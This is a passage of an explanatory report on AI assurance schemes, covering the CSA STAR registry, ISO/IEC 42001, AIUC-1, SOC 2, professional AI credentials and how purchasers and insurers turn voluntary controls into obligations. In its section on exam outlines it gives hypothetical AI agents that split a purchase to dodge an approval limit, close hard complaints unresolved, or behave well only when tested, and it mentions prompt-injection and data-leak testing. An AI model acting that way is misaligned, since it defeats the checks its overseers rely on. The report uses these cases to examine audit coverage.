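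The model did worse on harder tests. Voicu wrote eight pairs of controls that used nearly the same words but did different jobs, and the model distinguished only three. It often confused controls that assess a threat with controls that resist one. When she reworded controls without changing their meaning, its classification stayed the same 79% of the time, but it changed every time an edit was supposed to alter the answer. Its choices also matched published mappings for seven of the 11 controls that had one, though Voicu attributes the four disagreements to ambiguity in the mappings.

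This was a small test with one expert, and sorting controls is not the same as grading a supplier's answers. But confusing assessment with resistance would be a serious fault in a grader. The AICM has one control for analysing how attackers might fool a model (MDS-06) and another for hardening the model against them (MDS-07). A supplier might respond to the second by describing its testing programme in detail without mentioning any fixes. A grader with the weakness that Voicu found might miss this omission, which an auditor should notice.

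Sensitivity to wording would also make repeated attempts more valuable. If a questionnaire just below the pass mark had a one-in-five chance of passing each time the supplier reworded it, and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one pass in ten would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, with no change to the company's controls. When CSA launched the cloud version, it allowed non-members up to ten resubmissions for a $595 fee and gave members unlimited resubmissions for free. The real odds could be much lower, and many suppliers will use the feedback to fix real problems. CSA could check whether the grades reflect companies' controls by comparing them with auditors' findings at companies that go through Level 2, since those companies will have both.

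### Who has registered?

Security Boulevard's *Frameworks Don’t Build Trust. Adoption Does* named four companies on the AI registry as of May 2026: Anthropic, Microsoft, Sierra and Zendesk. Anthropic and Sierra, which sells AI customer-service agents, were on the registry early because they had posted their ISO/IEC 42001 certificates by its October 2025 launch, according to Cloud Security Alliance (2025). Posting a certificate alone did not earn Level 2. Smaller firms, including the education company Breakout Learning, have joined at Level 1.

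It is hard to say how many others there are. Security Boulevard gives more than 3,400 assessments for the whole STAR registry, while CSA's article on Valid-AI-ted gives more than 4,000. Neither figure separates AI services from cloud services, and most entries must be for cloud services, since CSA had been collecting those for 14 years before it opened the AI programme.

Security Boulevard also points out that the companies selling security products for monitoring AI agents and controlling which tools they can use are "conspicuously absent". These companies would gain from more demanding standards for everyone else, so their reluctance to submit to this one is awkward for CSA.

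Since June 2026, a company on the STAR registry that also holds a certificate under AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, can display the AIUC-1 trustmark on its entry, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. This gives companies another reason to register and puts more of a supplier's evidence in one place.

But buyers are unlikely to require a listing while so few AI suppliers are known to have one. A hospital that considered only the five companies named here would rule out most of the market, including suppliers with better evidence of their own. For now, an AI company that stays off the registry probably loses little, unless its customers already use STAR to choose their cloud suppliers.

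## What do ISO/IEC 42001, AIUC-1 and SOC 2 certify?

An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor examines how a company manages its AI, AIUC-1 testers question and attack an AI agent, and a SOC 2 accountant examines a service provider's controls. A company can reach Level 2 of STAR for AI through ISO/IEC 42001 or SOC 2, and can display an AIUC-1 trustmark on the same registry page. A buyer who sees all three might mistakenly assume that three auditors checked the same AI product.

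### ISO/IEC 42001: the company's management of AI

ISO/IEC 42001 has the same structure as ISO's standards for managing quality and information security, so a company with one of those certificates can reuse many of its procedures. Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), an edition identical to the international text, sets out the requirements in seven clauses, numbered 4 to 10:

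- Clause 4: the company decides which activities its AI management system will cover.
- Clause 5: senior managers adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities.
- Clause 6: the company assesses its risks and plans what to do about them.
- Clause 7: it provides money, competent staff and records.
- Clause 8: it carries out the plans.
- Clause 9: it monitors the results and audits itself.
- Clause 10: it corrects what has gone wrong.

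Clause 6 of ISO/IEC 42001 matters most for safety. It requires a company to set its own criteria for acceptable risk, assess the possible consequences for itself, individuals and society, choose controls, and have a manager approve the remaining risk. So two companies selling the same recruitment software could set very different limits on how often it wrongly rejects a good candidate, and both could conform to the standard.

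An annex lists 38 controls in nine areas, from data quality to relations with suppliers. Of these, 25 require the company to document something. One requires it to document how it tests an AI system and the criteria for using those tests. The accompanying guidance says the criteria could include acceptable error rates but doesn't specify any. Setting them would be hard because the standard covers both spam filters and software for diagnosing cancer.

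### What can a company leave out?

A company can certify some of its AI work and not the rest. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023) defines the "organization" that must meet the requirements as only the part of the company within the scope of the management system. A software firm could therefore certify its translation tool and leave out its medical chatbot. Amazon's cloud business, Google and Microsoft hold certificates for parts of their AI operations, according to CEPA.

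Within that scope, the company writes a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it needs and justifies each inclusion or exclusion. The company can leave out a control from the annex if its risk assessment shows that the control is unnecessary and no outside rule requires it. It can also add its own controls.

A hospital that buys finished AI software, for example, can sensibly exclude a control on preparing training data. But a company that underestimates a risk can use its faulty assessment to justify excluding the control that would have reduced that risk. The auditor is supposed to catch this, because the certifier must make sure the risk assessment reflects what the company actually does.

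Buyers can also do some checking if they can get the statement. The company only has to make its necessary controls available to interested parties "as appropriate", which gives it wide discretion to refuse. SAP, the German business-software company, publishes its statement.

### Who checks the certifiers?

ISO and IEC published a separate standard for certifiers, ISO/IEC 42006, in 2025. NABCB, India's accreditation board, reproduces the standard's requirements in its *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist for certifiers applying for accreditation.

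An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor needs at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, including one year with AI systems. Auditors also need 24 hours of training and some experience of auditing other management systems. The team leader must normally have taken part in three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but until the end of 2027 three information-security audits are also accepted, because few people have yet audited AI management.

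One year is not long for someone who may have to judge how a leading laboratory tests its models, but the team as a whole must understand machine learning and can bring in technical experts.

The certifier may not advise its client on managing AI, carry out the client's internal audits or outsource the certification audit. These rules remove some conflicts of interest, but the client still chooses and pays the certifier.

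The first audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors read the company's documents and decide whether it is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, they interview staff, watch people work and sample records to find out whether the company follows its own policies. They must also check whether it has achieved its objectives. If an objective was to keep wrong answers below 1%, for example, the auditors should ask for the results as well as the written procedure.

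A company may not want to show auditors its source code or raw data. The certifier then has to decide whether it can do an adequate audit without them. If it can't, the audit has to wait until the two sides agree on access.

Someone who did not take part in the audit makes the final decision on certification. The company must correct any major failure before it gets the certificate, but for a minor one it needs only an acceptable plan to fix it. The certificate normally lasts three years, and the auditors return at least once a year during that time.

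The certificate must identify the version of the statement of applicability it is based on, so a buyer knows which document to ask for. It must also state that it does not authorise the company to label its products. The company can advertise that its management system is certified, but it can't put the mark on a chatbot as if an auditor had approved it.

UKAS, the British accreditor, ran a pilot before it accredited anyone to certify against ISO/IEC 42001. The first group of seven certifiers included BSI, LRQA and Schellman. UKAS watched audits in Britain, the United States, China and India, and BSI was the first certifier to complete the pilot.

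Sources give different dates for BSI's UKAS accreditation. BSI (2025) announced it on 17 November 2025, but CEPA dates it to January 2026, the month BMTA's *BSI achieves first UKAS accreditation for AI management system certification* (2026) appeared. The January date probably reflects later publicity.

The Dutch national body had also accredited BSI by then, and BSI (2026) announced American accreditation in March 2026. UKAS had accredited ISOQAR, another of the seven in the pilot, by the same month, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026).

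In its 2025 announcement, BSI warned of a possible "wild west" of unaccredited firms selling AI audits. BSI competes with those firms, but the warning is fair. A buyer can't tell from the name ISO/IEC 42001 whether an accreditor has examined the certifier, so the buyer has to look for the accreditor's name on the certificate. Accredited certifiers must also confirm a certificate's status and scope to anyone who asks.

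### How many companies have adopted ISO/IEC 42001?

The best available figure on uptake of ISO/IEC 42001 comes from research that BSI published in October 2025, in which 26% of business leaders said their organisation was taking steps to align with the standard. This measures interest rather than certification, since a company can take steps for years without hiring an auditor. BSI also sells the audits, so it stands to gain from a high figure.

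Among the developers of the most capable models, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft held certificates by the second half of 2026. Meta is not on CEPA's list of holders, though the list may be incomplete.

### AIUC-1: the agent under test

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, launched AIUC-1 in 2025. The standard has more than 50 controls in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and societal risks. It leaves a company's general security, such as its office network and staff laptops, to standards like ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2.

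The main difference between AIUC-1 and ISO/IEC 42001 is that AIUC-1 requires someone to test the agent. According to Schellman, which audits companies against AIUC-1, AIUC first helps the company fix any gaps in its policies and technology. It then tests the agent for hallucinations (invented information presented as fact), prompt injection, data leaks, unsafe use of software tools and harmful outputs. Finally, an independent auditor examines the evidence and decides whether the company meets the standard. BSI also does some of this work. According to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, BSI audits the company's governance, policies, processes and operational controls.

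*AIUC-1*, a Zeno.FM podcast with staff from AIUC and Schellman, divides the evidence into adversarial tests, technical controls and policies. To check for data leaks, for example, a tester might pose as one customer and try to get another customer's address from the agent. An auditor might then read the code that limits which records the agent can open, and the policy on who may change that code.

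myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations* reproduces a mandatory control under which a company appoints outside experts to evaluate its agent's hallucinations at least every three months. LatticeFlow lists similar controls for harmful outputs (including angry responses, bias and deception), for subjects the agent should avoid and for any other risks the company has identified.

AIUC also updates the standard every quarter. Both schedules make sense because a company might replace the model behind its agent several times between annual audits. Even so, a test is weak evidence about a model that the company installs afterward.

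AIUC writes the standard, helps companies meet it and then runs the tests, which an ISO certifier could not do. The use of an independent auditor makes this less worrying. The auditor, Schellman, says it acts only as an assessor, not a consultant. But much of the evidence Schellman assesses presumably comes from AIUC's tests, so an agent could pass because the tests were too easy.

The speakers on Zeno.FM argue that insurance gives the tester "skin in the game". AIUC connects certification to insurance cover through the Lloyd's of London market. If AIUC passes an unreliable agent, the agent's mistakes should lead to claims.

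This gives AIUC an advantage over a certifier that has already been paid by the time anything goes wrong. The size of the advantage depends on how much of each claim AIUC would bear itself, rather than the insurers at Lloyd's. It is also limited to harms that lead to claims. If an agent gives slightly worse advice to customers who write poor English, those customers may never find out, and so may never file a claim.

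Insurers also need to know which controls reduce losses, but they have little history to learn from. AIUC has proposed to the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the global financial system, that AI incident reports record what failed, which control prevented or limited the loss, and what a later reassessment found. With enough such reports, an insurer could compare losses at companies with and without a given control.

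According to Zeno.FM, the resulting audit report runs to about 100 pages and replaces roughly 70% of the usual exchange over security questionnaires. The 70% estimate comes from people who sell the certification. If the true figure is even half that, many suppliers will find AIUC-1 attractive whether or not it makes their agents safer.

### SOC 2: controls at a service company

SOC 2 is older and much more general. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets the criteria, which fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Only security is required, and the company chooses whether to include any of the others. The company then describes its system and controls and hires an accountant to give an opinion on them.

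There are two types of report. In a Type 1 report, the accountant assesses whether the controls are well designed on a particular date. In a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether they worked over a period, often three to twelve months. A Type 2 report is much better evidence that employees follow the rules when no auditor is present.

None of the five categories is specific to AI, and the 2022 revision of the accompanying guidance did not add one. An accountant can still apply the general criteria to an AI company. For example, the company might have a control requiring two engineers to approve every new version of its model. The accountant can check 20 versions for both approvals without finding out whether the model's answers got better or worse.

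A company can have its accountant examine AI more closely by adding criteria from outside SOC 2, as the attestation route to STAR for AI Level 2 does with the AI Controls Matrix. An ordinary SOC 2 report from an AI company may not cover the model at all.

### An agent that invents a refund policy

Suppose a software company sells an AI customer-service agent to a furniture shop. The shop gives refunds for 30 days. A customer asks about returning a sofa, and the agent replies that the limit is 90 days. The customer waits two months, sends the sofa back and demands a refund.

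The software company has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, an AIUC-1 certificate and a SOC 2 report. The table shows how each scheme relates to the mistake.

| Scheme | What the auditor or tester would examine | Likely evidence |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Whether the company sets limits on wrong answers, watches for them and deals with the causes | Test criteria and results, event logs, complaints, records of corrections |
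| AIUC-1 | How often the agent invents answers under test, and what safeguards the company has | Outside testers' reports, code, written policies |
| SOC 2 | Whether employees follow the controls that the company described | Approvals for changes to the agent, access lists, incident records |

The company would not lose its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate over the wrong answer alone. Suppose the company accepts errors in up to 1% of answers about refunds, and its tests find errors in 0.5%. The agent is within that limit, and ISO sets no maximum error rate for the auditor to apply instead. The auditor could still question whether 1% was a reasonable limit, given what a mistaken refund costs.

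The company would be in more trouble if it had never tested answers about refunds, or if customers had complained for months and nobody had investigated. Clause 10 requires the company to correct a failure to meet requirements, find the cause, look for similar failures and check that the correction worked. An auditor who found no record of this should report a nonconformity. The certifier must suspend the certificate if the management system has "persistently or seriously failed" to meet the requirements, but a company that fixes the problem promptly would normally keep its certificate.

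The auditor might also find that the agent was repeating the shop's old policy, which allowed 90 days, because nobody had given it the new one. One of the annex's controls covers how the software company divides responsibilities with its customers, so the auditor could ask who was supposed to update the text.

All this could happen long after the customer returned the sofa, because the auditors may visit only once a year. The certifier can send them at short notice to investigate a complaint, but only if somebody complains to the certifier, and most customers will complain to the shop instead.

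Testing under AIUC-1 is more likely to catch the problem before a customer does. A tester with a copy of the shop's policy could ask the agent about refunds in many ways and compare the answers with the policy. If the agent invents a policy once in every 200 answers, and the errors are independent, the chance that 100 questions reveal at least one error is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. With 1,000 questions, it is more than 99%.

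The tester also has to examine the right version of the agent, because the software company may have hundreds of customers, each with its own refund policy. An agent that answers correctly for a bookshop may still get the furniture shop's policy wrong, especially if that policy has exceptions.

It is less certain that the company would lose its AIUC-1 certificate over a bad result. The hallucination control requires outside experts to evaluate the agent, but its one-sentence description does not set a maximum error rate. Skipping the quarterly evaluation would clearly breach a mandatory control, but if the agent did badly, the outcome would depend on where AIUC set the pass mark. If the agent could also pay out refunds by itself, the tests for unsafe use of tools would become relevant, and a failure there would be more expensive.

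A SOC 2 audit produces an accountant's report rather than a certificate that can be withdrawn. If an employee had changed the agent's refund instructions without the required approval, the accountant might find this in a sample of changes and list it as an exception. Enough serious exceptions would lead to a qualified opinion, which customers would see in the report.

But if every control worked and the model made up the 90 days, a SOC 2 report limited to security probably would not mention the error. The processing integrity category, which concerns whether a system's processing is complete and accurate, is more relevant. It would help only if the company had chosen it and had described a control over the agent's answers.

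The shop would therefore do better to ask its supplier for the latest hallucination test results, including how many questions the testers asked and whose policies they used, than to count the supplier's certificates. If the shop were more worried about theft of its customers' addresses, it would do better to start with the SOC 2 report.

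## What do the professional AI credentials test?

Individuals as well as companies can earn AI certificates. A hospital hiring its first AI risk manager may have nobody on staff who can judge the candidates, so it may ask for a professional credential in the job advertisement. People who want the job then study for the exam, and training firms teach what is on it.

A certifier can set a standard through its exam without telling any company what to do. It decides which tasks make up the job, how many questions each group of tasks gets and what counts as a right answer. If enough employers hire based on the exam, its outline becomes the working definition of a competent practitioner, and candidates have little reason to study anything it leaves out.

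### How the Pentagon hired by certificate

The US Defense Department required professional certificates for computer security jobs on a large scale. Directive 8570.1 set the policy in 2004. The department's *Information Assurance Workforce Improvement Program* (2005), the manual that implemented it, sorted the jobs into categories and levels and required people at each level to hold a certificate from an approved list.

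As amended in 2015, the manual gave military and civilian staff in technical security posts six months to get the right certificate. Those who missed the deadline lost privileged access, the permissions that administrators need to run a system. The department had to move them to other duties unless they worked under supervision or had a waiver. New civilian employees had to accept certification as a "condition of employment", and contractors needed the basic certificate before they started.

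This was a binding standard, since people who refused it could not keep the job. It also gave private certifiers some control over government staff, who had to follow their certifier's renewal rules. For the CISSP, ISC2's security qualification, this meant 120 hours of further training every three years. The department paid for its own employees' training and certificates, so the certifiers had a dependable customer.

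Besides exams, the department always required technical staff to pass a practical evaluation at work and to qualify on the systems they supported.

Certificates became less important when the Department of Defense's *Cyberspace Workforce Qualification and Management Program* (2023) replaced the old manual. Employees can now substitute a suitable degree or an approved training course for a certificate, though they still have to qualify on the job. To get onto the department's approved list, a certificate needs accreditation under ISO/IEC 17024, the standard for bodies that certify people. An independent reviewer then checks that it covers at least 70% of the job's core tasks, knowledge and skills, and a departmental board votes on it.

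The department describes the job first and then asks whether an exam fits it. For its AI exams, ISACA does both itself. It consults specialists and industry leaders, but no employer has given it a settled description of what an AI auditor does.

### ISACA's three exams

ISACA has launched three AI credentials since 2025: Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA), Advanced in AI Security Management (AAISM) and Advanced in AI Risk (AAIR). Each exam has 90 questions. The domains and weights in the table come from ISACA's *What is covered on the AAIA exam?*, *What is covered on the AAISM exam?* and *What is covered on the AAIR exam?*. The fees come from two exam-preparation sites, ExamPal for AAIA and Open Exam Prep for the others, and may be out of date.

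| Credential | Domains and their share of the exam | What candidates must already have | Fee for ISACA members |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAIA (2025) | AI governance and risk, 33%; AI operations, 46%; AI auditing tools and techniques, 21% | A listed audit or accountancy credential | $459 |
| AAISM (2025) | AI governance and program management, 31%; AI risk management, 31%; AI technologies and controls, 38% | CISM or CISSP | $459, plus $50 to apply |
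| AAIR (2026) | AI risk governance and framework integration, 37%; AI life cycle risk management, 21%; AI risk program management, 42% | One of 25 listed credentials, and experience in IT risk or advisory work | $575, plus $50 to apply |

ISACA's launch announcement for AAIR gives the association's total membership, more than 195,000, but not the number of people who hold its AI credentials. It is therefore hard to tell whether an employer who asked for such a credential would find many applicants.

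### The "safety" credentials from CSA and IAPP

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Trusted AI Safety Expert (TAISE) Certificate*, developed with Northeastern University, is easier to get. It has no prerequisites and costs $795, including training and two exam attempts. The exam has 60 multiple-choice questions, six on each of ten modules, and the pass mark is 80%.

Only one module in the Trusted AI Safety Expert exam, "Introduction to AI Security and Safety", has "safety" in its title. It accounts for 10% of the marks and also covers security. A candidate who got all six of its questions wrong and everything else right would pass with 90%.

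Candidates take the TAISE exam online, open-book and unsupervised (Theimer, 2025, *Introducing TAISE*). Open books are reasonable, because people can look things up at work too. The lack of supervision is a bigger problem for employers, who can't be sure that the person named on the certificate answered the questions. The Cloud Security Alliance classes the digital badge as "Foundational", which seems a fairer description than "Expert".

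The IAPP's Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP) credential mainly tests knowledge of law and company procedure. According to Open Exam Prep, the exam has 100 questions and costs $649 for members and $799 for others. Its four domains cover the foundations of AI governance, relevant laws and standards, the development of AI systems, and their deployment and use.

IAPP's *Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional* says that a holder "can ensure safety and trust" in the development and deployment of AI. Passing the exam is weak evidence of that ability, because IAPP's *AIGP Study Guide* (2026) recommends a minimum of only 30 hours of study. The credential is better evidence that someone knows which laws apply to an AI system and which questions to ask its developers.

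### Is a security credential the right entry requirement?

Only people who hold the CISSP or ISACA's own Certified Information Security Manager (CISM) credential are eligible for AAISM. ISACA calls these the "pre-eminent security management credentials" and intends AAISM to add knowledge of AI to them.

This rule is useful to employers because both credentials require professional experience as well as an exam. An AAISM holder has therefore probably dealt with intrusions, budgets and uncooperative colleagues before.

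But the experience it guarantees is in security. ISACA requires a prior credential but only advises that candidates "should have some experience" with AI systems. A security manager who already holds a CISSP or CISM can take the exam even if their company bought its first chatbot last year, while a researcher who has spent five years testing whether language models mislead their users must first earn one of those credentials.

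ISACA also gains from requiring AAISM candidates to hold a CISM or CISSP, because anyone with neither has a reason to pay for ISACA's own CISM first. This is less of a concern because a competitor sells the CISSP. The bigger problem would come if employers required the AAISM for running AI security, because they would then be choosing only from people who had already made a career in conventional security.

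The other two exams are open to more professions. AAIA accepts several accountancy credentials if the holder works in IT audit or advisory roles, and some of the 25 credentials AAIR accepts are from outside computer security. ISACA explains that AAIR doesn't teach the basics of IT risk, so candidates need to know them already. That is a sensible reason to require some background, though an equally advanced course could require a background in machine learning.

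When ISACA introduced AAIA, it wrote that AI brings risks from a technology "not widely understood by IT auditors", who need to learn about models, data science and statistics. Teaching an auditor some statistics may be easier than teaching a statistician to audit, but preparing for a 90-question exam can't make either an expert in the other's field.

### What the outlines contain on AI misbehaviour

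None of ISACA's three outlines mentions deception by an AI system or goals that its developers did not intend. One AAIA task is to check that AI systems are "aligned to business objectives", but "aligned" has a different meaning in AI safety. An auditor could confirm that a company bought a customer-service agent to resolve complaints faster, and that complaints now close faster, without discovering that the agent closes difficult ones unresolved.

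Human oversight appears in all three. AAIA covers supervision of AI systems' outputs, impacts and decisions in its 46% domain. AAIR includes "ownership, oversight, and accountability" in its 37% domain, and candidates are also expected to assess human oversight at critical decision points. AAISM lists human oversight of inputs and outputs as one of its 22 tasks. The nearest topic in its outline is "privacy, ethical, trust and safety controls", in the 38% domain.

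These percentages apply to whole domains, so oversight gets a much smaller share. The AAIA domain has seven topics, and if ISACA divided its roughly 41 questions equally among them, supervision would get about six. On the same assumption, the oversight topic in AAIR would get five or six, and AAISM would have about seven questions on privacy, ethics, trust and safety combined.

The oversight tasks in the outlines cover what people should check, but the outlines do not mention that an AI system might work around those checks. Suppose an AI purchasing agent may spend up to $500 without approval, and it splits a $2,000 order into four $500 orders. A risk manager could confirm that the approval rule exists and is in force. An experienced auditor might also sample the small orders, because dishonest employees split invoices in the same way. AAIA's domain on audit techniques includes sampling,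 so AAIA holders should be well prepared to find the split orders, even though the outline contains no instruction to suspect the AI.

Capability evaluation also does not appear by name. It means testing what a model can do, such as whether it could break into a server. AAIA includes "testing techniques for AI solutions" in its 46% domain, AAIR includes model testing and validation in its 21% domain, and AAISM has a task on testing and managing vulnerabilities. A course on any of these topics could teach capability evaluation, or it could teach only how to check whether a model gives accurate answers.

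Attackers get much more attention. AAIR gives "threats, vulnerabilities, and attacks" as its examples of risk scenarios. ISACA launched AAISM alongside a poll in which 95% of respondents worried that bad actors would exploit generative AI. Theimer justifies TAISE by citing security threats, privacy, ethical and legal risks, and a shortage of skills. The public summary in the Cloud Security Alliance's *TAISE Curriculum Overview* (2025) adds bias and explainability (working out why a model gave a particular answer).

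An exam may cover topics that its outline does not list. A question on testing, for example, could describe a model that behaves well only when it detects a test, and candidates would have to know how to respond. But candidates and training firms use the outlines to decide what to study, and few will spend much time on deceptive models if the outline omits them.

Multiple-choice exams also favour settled knowledge, because every question needs an answer that the certifier can defend. Specialists agree much more on how to revoke a stolen password than on how to show that a model has no hidden aims. When people asked whether AAISM would keep up with advances in AI, ISACA replied that its exams focus on knowledge that "will remain relevant for the foreseeable future". This focus is fair to candidates, who don't want their certificates to go out of date, but it will tend to keep newer research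 out of the exams. IAPP added material to its exam in February 2026 to reflect changes in the field, so exams can change fairly quickly if the certifier wants them to.

### Should AI assurance become a profession yet?

AI assurance is the work of checking AI systems and the companies behind them, then reporting whether others should trust them. For *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 people with experience of this work or of related standards and training. The study was a joint project of two research bodies, the British Ada Lovelace Institute and the American Center for Democracy and Technology.

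The interviewees agreed on the purpose of assurance but not on what it consists of. Some from financial services wanted to reserve the word "audit" for work with defined standards and consequences, while others used it as a convenient label for whatever they sold. They also disagreed about who should certify practitioners and who should set the standards, and Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace* reported that people from several organisations thought their own was best placed to lead.

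Most agreed that assurance needs technical knowledge, legal knowledge and experience of managing risk, and that one person is unlikely to be expert in all three. They preferred teams of specialists. Groves and colleagues suggest, for example, that a sociologist who knows how discrimination works in housing could help design fairness tests for software that allocates homes. That sociologist could not take any of ISACA's exams without one of the listed credentials.

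Groves and colleagues recommend dividing certificates into separate tracks, so that a practitioner can prove expertise in one kind of work. This would suit capability evaluation well, because a certifier could add a track for people who test models for dangerous abilities without requiring every accountant to learn that work.

The British government is also moving in stages. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) compared three ways of improving quality: certifying practitioners, certifying the methods they use and accrediting their firms. The government chose to start with practitioners, but warned that setting up a regulated professional body immediately "may be premature". A consortium would first write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and identify the information that assurance firms need from their clients. Certification would come later, probably starting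 with AI auditors.

The case for waiting is strong. An exam needs right answers, and practitioners who disagree about what an audit is will also disagree about the answers. The government objected to certifying methods for a similar reason, fearing that it would suggest a consensus that does not exist. Mistakes could also be hard to undo. The Pentagon took just over 17 years to replace its 2005 manual, and people who have paid for a credential, along with the firms that teach it, have a financial interest in employers continuing to ask for it.

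Delay also has drawbacks, because customers without a credential to go by may choose whoever has the best sales presentation. Britain already had more than 500 companies selling AI assurance goods and services in 2024, and the government described the quality of what they sell as unclear. It found some certificates for individuals, but none from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditor. Groves and colleagues argue that the lack of firm evidence on which methods work should not hold up efforts to use assurance, as long as the rules can change as people learn more.

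A profession can also set some of its rules before researchers agree on how to test models. One interviewee stressed the difference between helping a company prepare for an audit and being its auditor. A code of ethics can forbid doing both for the same client, and an exam can test whether candidates understand why.

The consortium, chaired by BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, started work in June 2026, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026). BCS had called for AI assurance professionals to be registered and sells its own certificate in ethical AI, so it has an interest in the outcome. The consortium will spend its first year on the code and the skills framework, so a certification scheme is unlikely before the middle of 2027. By then ISACA's audit exam will have been on sale for about two years, and British employers may already be using it to decide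 who is a competent AI auditor. The consortium could still check the existing exams against its own description of the job, as the Pentagon does now.

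## How do voluntary AI controls become obligations?

A company can ignore the AI Controls Matrix, and an auditor can ignore ISACA's exams, until a customer, insurer or government makes one of them a condition of something the company or auditor wants. For AI, the best-documented condition is one that Microsoft sets as a customer.

### What Microsoft demands of its suppliers

Microsoft's *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2026) requires any company that supplies Microsoft with an AI system to have an outside party check how it manages AI. A supplier first fills in a profile of the data and systems it will handle. Microsoft then sends the supplier the matching parts of its Data Protection Requirements. The supplier has 90 days to declare that it complies, and must repeat the declaration every year.

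Microsoft's AI suppliers also have to satisfy Section K, the part of its supplier requirements that covers AI. They can hire an assessor to check them against Section K or submit an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which Microsoft accepts because it considers the standard a close match to Section K. The requirement applies to companies that develop AI systems and to those that only install or run other people's, so a consultancy that sets up someone else's chatbot for Microsoft needs the same evidence as the chatbot's developer.

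A supplier that has done all this gets a "Green" status. One that misses the deadline turns "Red", and Microsoft's purchasing software then blocks new orders. The staff who run the programme have no authority to extend the 90-day deadline.

The guide also lets assessors qualify with private credentials, whether through an accountancy body, as certified ISO auditors, or with certifications from privacy and security organisations such as the IAPP and ISACA. They must know the subject well enough to do the work, but Microsoft does not require an AI credential, so someone with an older privacy qualification might be eligible to assess Section K.

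The supplier chooses and pays the assessor. It must fix every failure before the assessor sends Microsoft a letter, so any letter Microsoft receives reports no outstanding failures. This requirement gets problems fixed, but it gives Microsoft less information than a SOC 2 report would.

Microsoft used to be stricter about ISO/IEC 42001. It added Section K in September 2024, according to Schellman's *Microsoft's SSPA Program Update* (2025). The April 2025 edition of Microsoft's *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2025) required the certificate for "Sensitive Use" systems, which included credit scoring, medical diagnosis and university admissions. The March 2026 edition lets all AI suppliers choose the assessment instead. The guide does not explain the change, but Microsoft may have found that too few certifiers were ready, since accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 was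 only just starting in 2025.

ISO/IEC 42001 was binding on a small group of companies for about a year. In mid-2025, a firm would have needed the certificate to sell credit-scoring software to Microsoft, which would have accepted no other evidence. Microsoft still requires an outside check, but no longer requires the certificate.

Suppliers may still prefer the certificate, because a Section K assessment is of little use to anyone but Microsoft. Suppose an assessment costs $15,000 a year, a certificate costs $40,000 a year, and three customers each accept either the certificate or their own assessment. Three assessments would cost $45,000, so the supplier would save $5,000 a year by getting certified, even though no customer insisted on it.

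Auditors help turn voluntary AI controls into obligations. When Microsoft published a draft of its first AI requirements in 2024, Schellman's *An Overview of Microsoft DPR* pointed out references to ISO/IEC 42001 that suppliers "may want to take advantage of". Schellman sells ISO/IEC 42001 audits, and the Cloud Security Alliance republished the article on its website.

### Insurance

Obligations are harder to trace in insurance because policies and prices are mostly private. An insurer can refuse to cover a company that lacks a certain control. It can also ask about the control on the application form and hold the company to its answer.

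The second method already has consequences in computer security. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a federal court in Illinois to cancel a cyber policy held by International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. Travelers alleged that the manufacturer had wrongly claimed on its insurance form to require a second proof of identity, besides a password, for remote access to its systems. The two companies agreed to cancel the policy over this answer, although no law had required the manufacturer to use that control.

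An AI company could be in the same position if it tells its insurer that outsiders test its agent every three months and then skips the tests.

AIUC-1, with its Lloyd's cover, is the clearest link between an AI certificate and insurance. But a company that refuses AIUC-1 loses only that offer of cover, and another insurer may accept other evidence. There is also a lack of evidence that AI certificates lower premiums. A 15% discount on a $100,000 premium would save a company $15,000, less than the $40,000 cost of the certificate in the earlier example.

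Pressure to adopt voluntary AI controls could grow as ordinary policies stop covering AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. A company whose insurer adopts one of these clauses has to go without that cover or buy it separately from a specialist insurer, which has more power to set conditions.

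### Public purchasing

Public buyers accepted CSA's cloud registry as one of several kinds of evidence. For AI, the American and British governments have so far written their own terms and have not made a private certificate a general condition of bidding.

In April 2025, the White House budget office issued two memoranda on AI, M-25-21 on its use and M-25-22 on its purchase. Before an agency uses AI for a decision with serious effects on people, such as whether someone gets a benefit, it must test the system and assess its impact. It must then monitor the system and keep a human in a position to intervene. The agency can hardly carry out these duties without information from the supplier, so they also reach the supplier through the contract.

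A third memorandum, M-26-04, issued in December 2025, covers large language models. Agencies that buy one should obtain, among other things, an acceptable-use policy and a model card or similar document. If a developer has left something out of its model card, a federal customer can now ask for it before signing. The administration has changed several of its AI policies in 2026, so a bidder should check the terms of each tender.

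In Britain, the Procurement Act 2023 makes it difficult for any single certificate to become compulsory, because a public body that asks bidders for a particular qualification must also accept equivalents. A department that asked for ISO/IEC 42001, for instance, would have to consider a bidder who offered comparable evidence.

For many contracts involving personal data, British departments ask for Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate of basic computer security, or proof of equivalent controls. Government guidance also gives buyers optional questions about whether a bidder used AI to write its tender or will use it to deliver the service. A supplier of AI agents could therefore have to prove that it has basic security controls but only be asked to disclose its use of agents.

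### Colorado and Texas: legal protection for following a framework

A legislature can reward companies for following a private standard without ordering them to. The usual device is a safe harbour, which protects a company from some legal claims if it can show that it followed a named framework.

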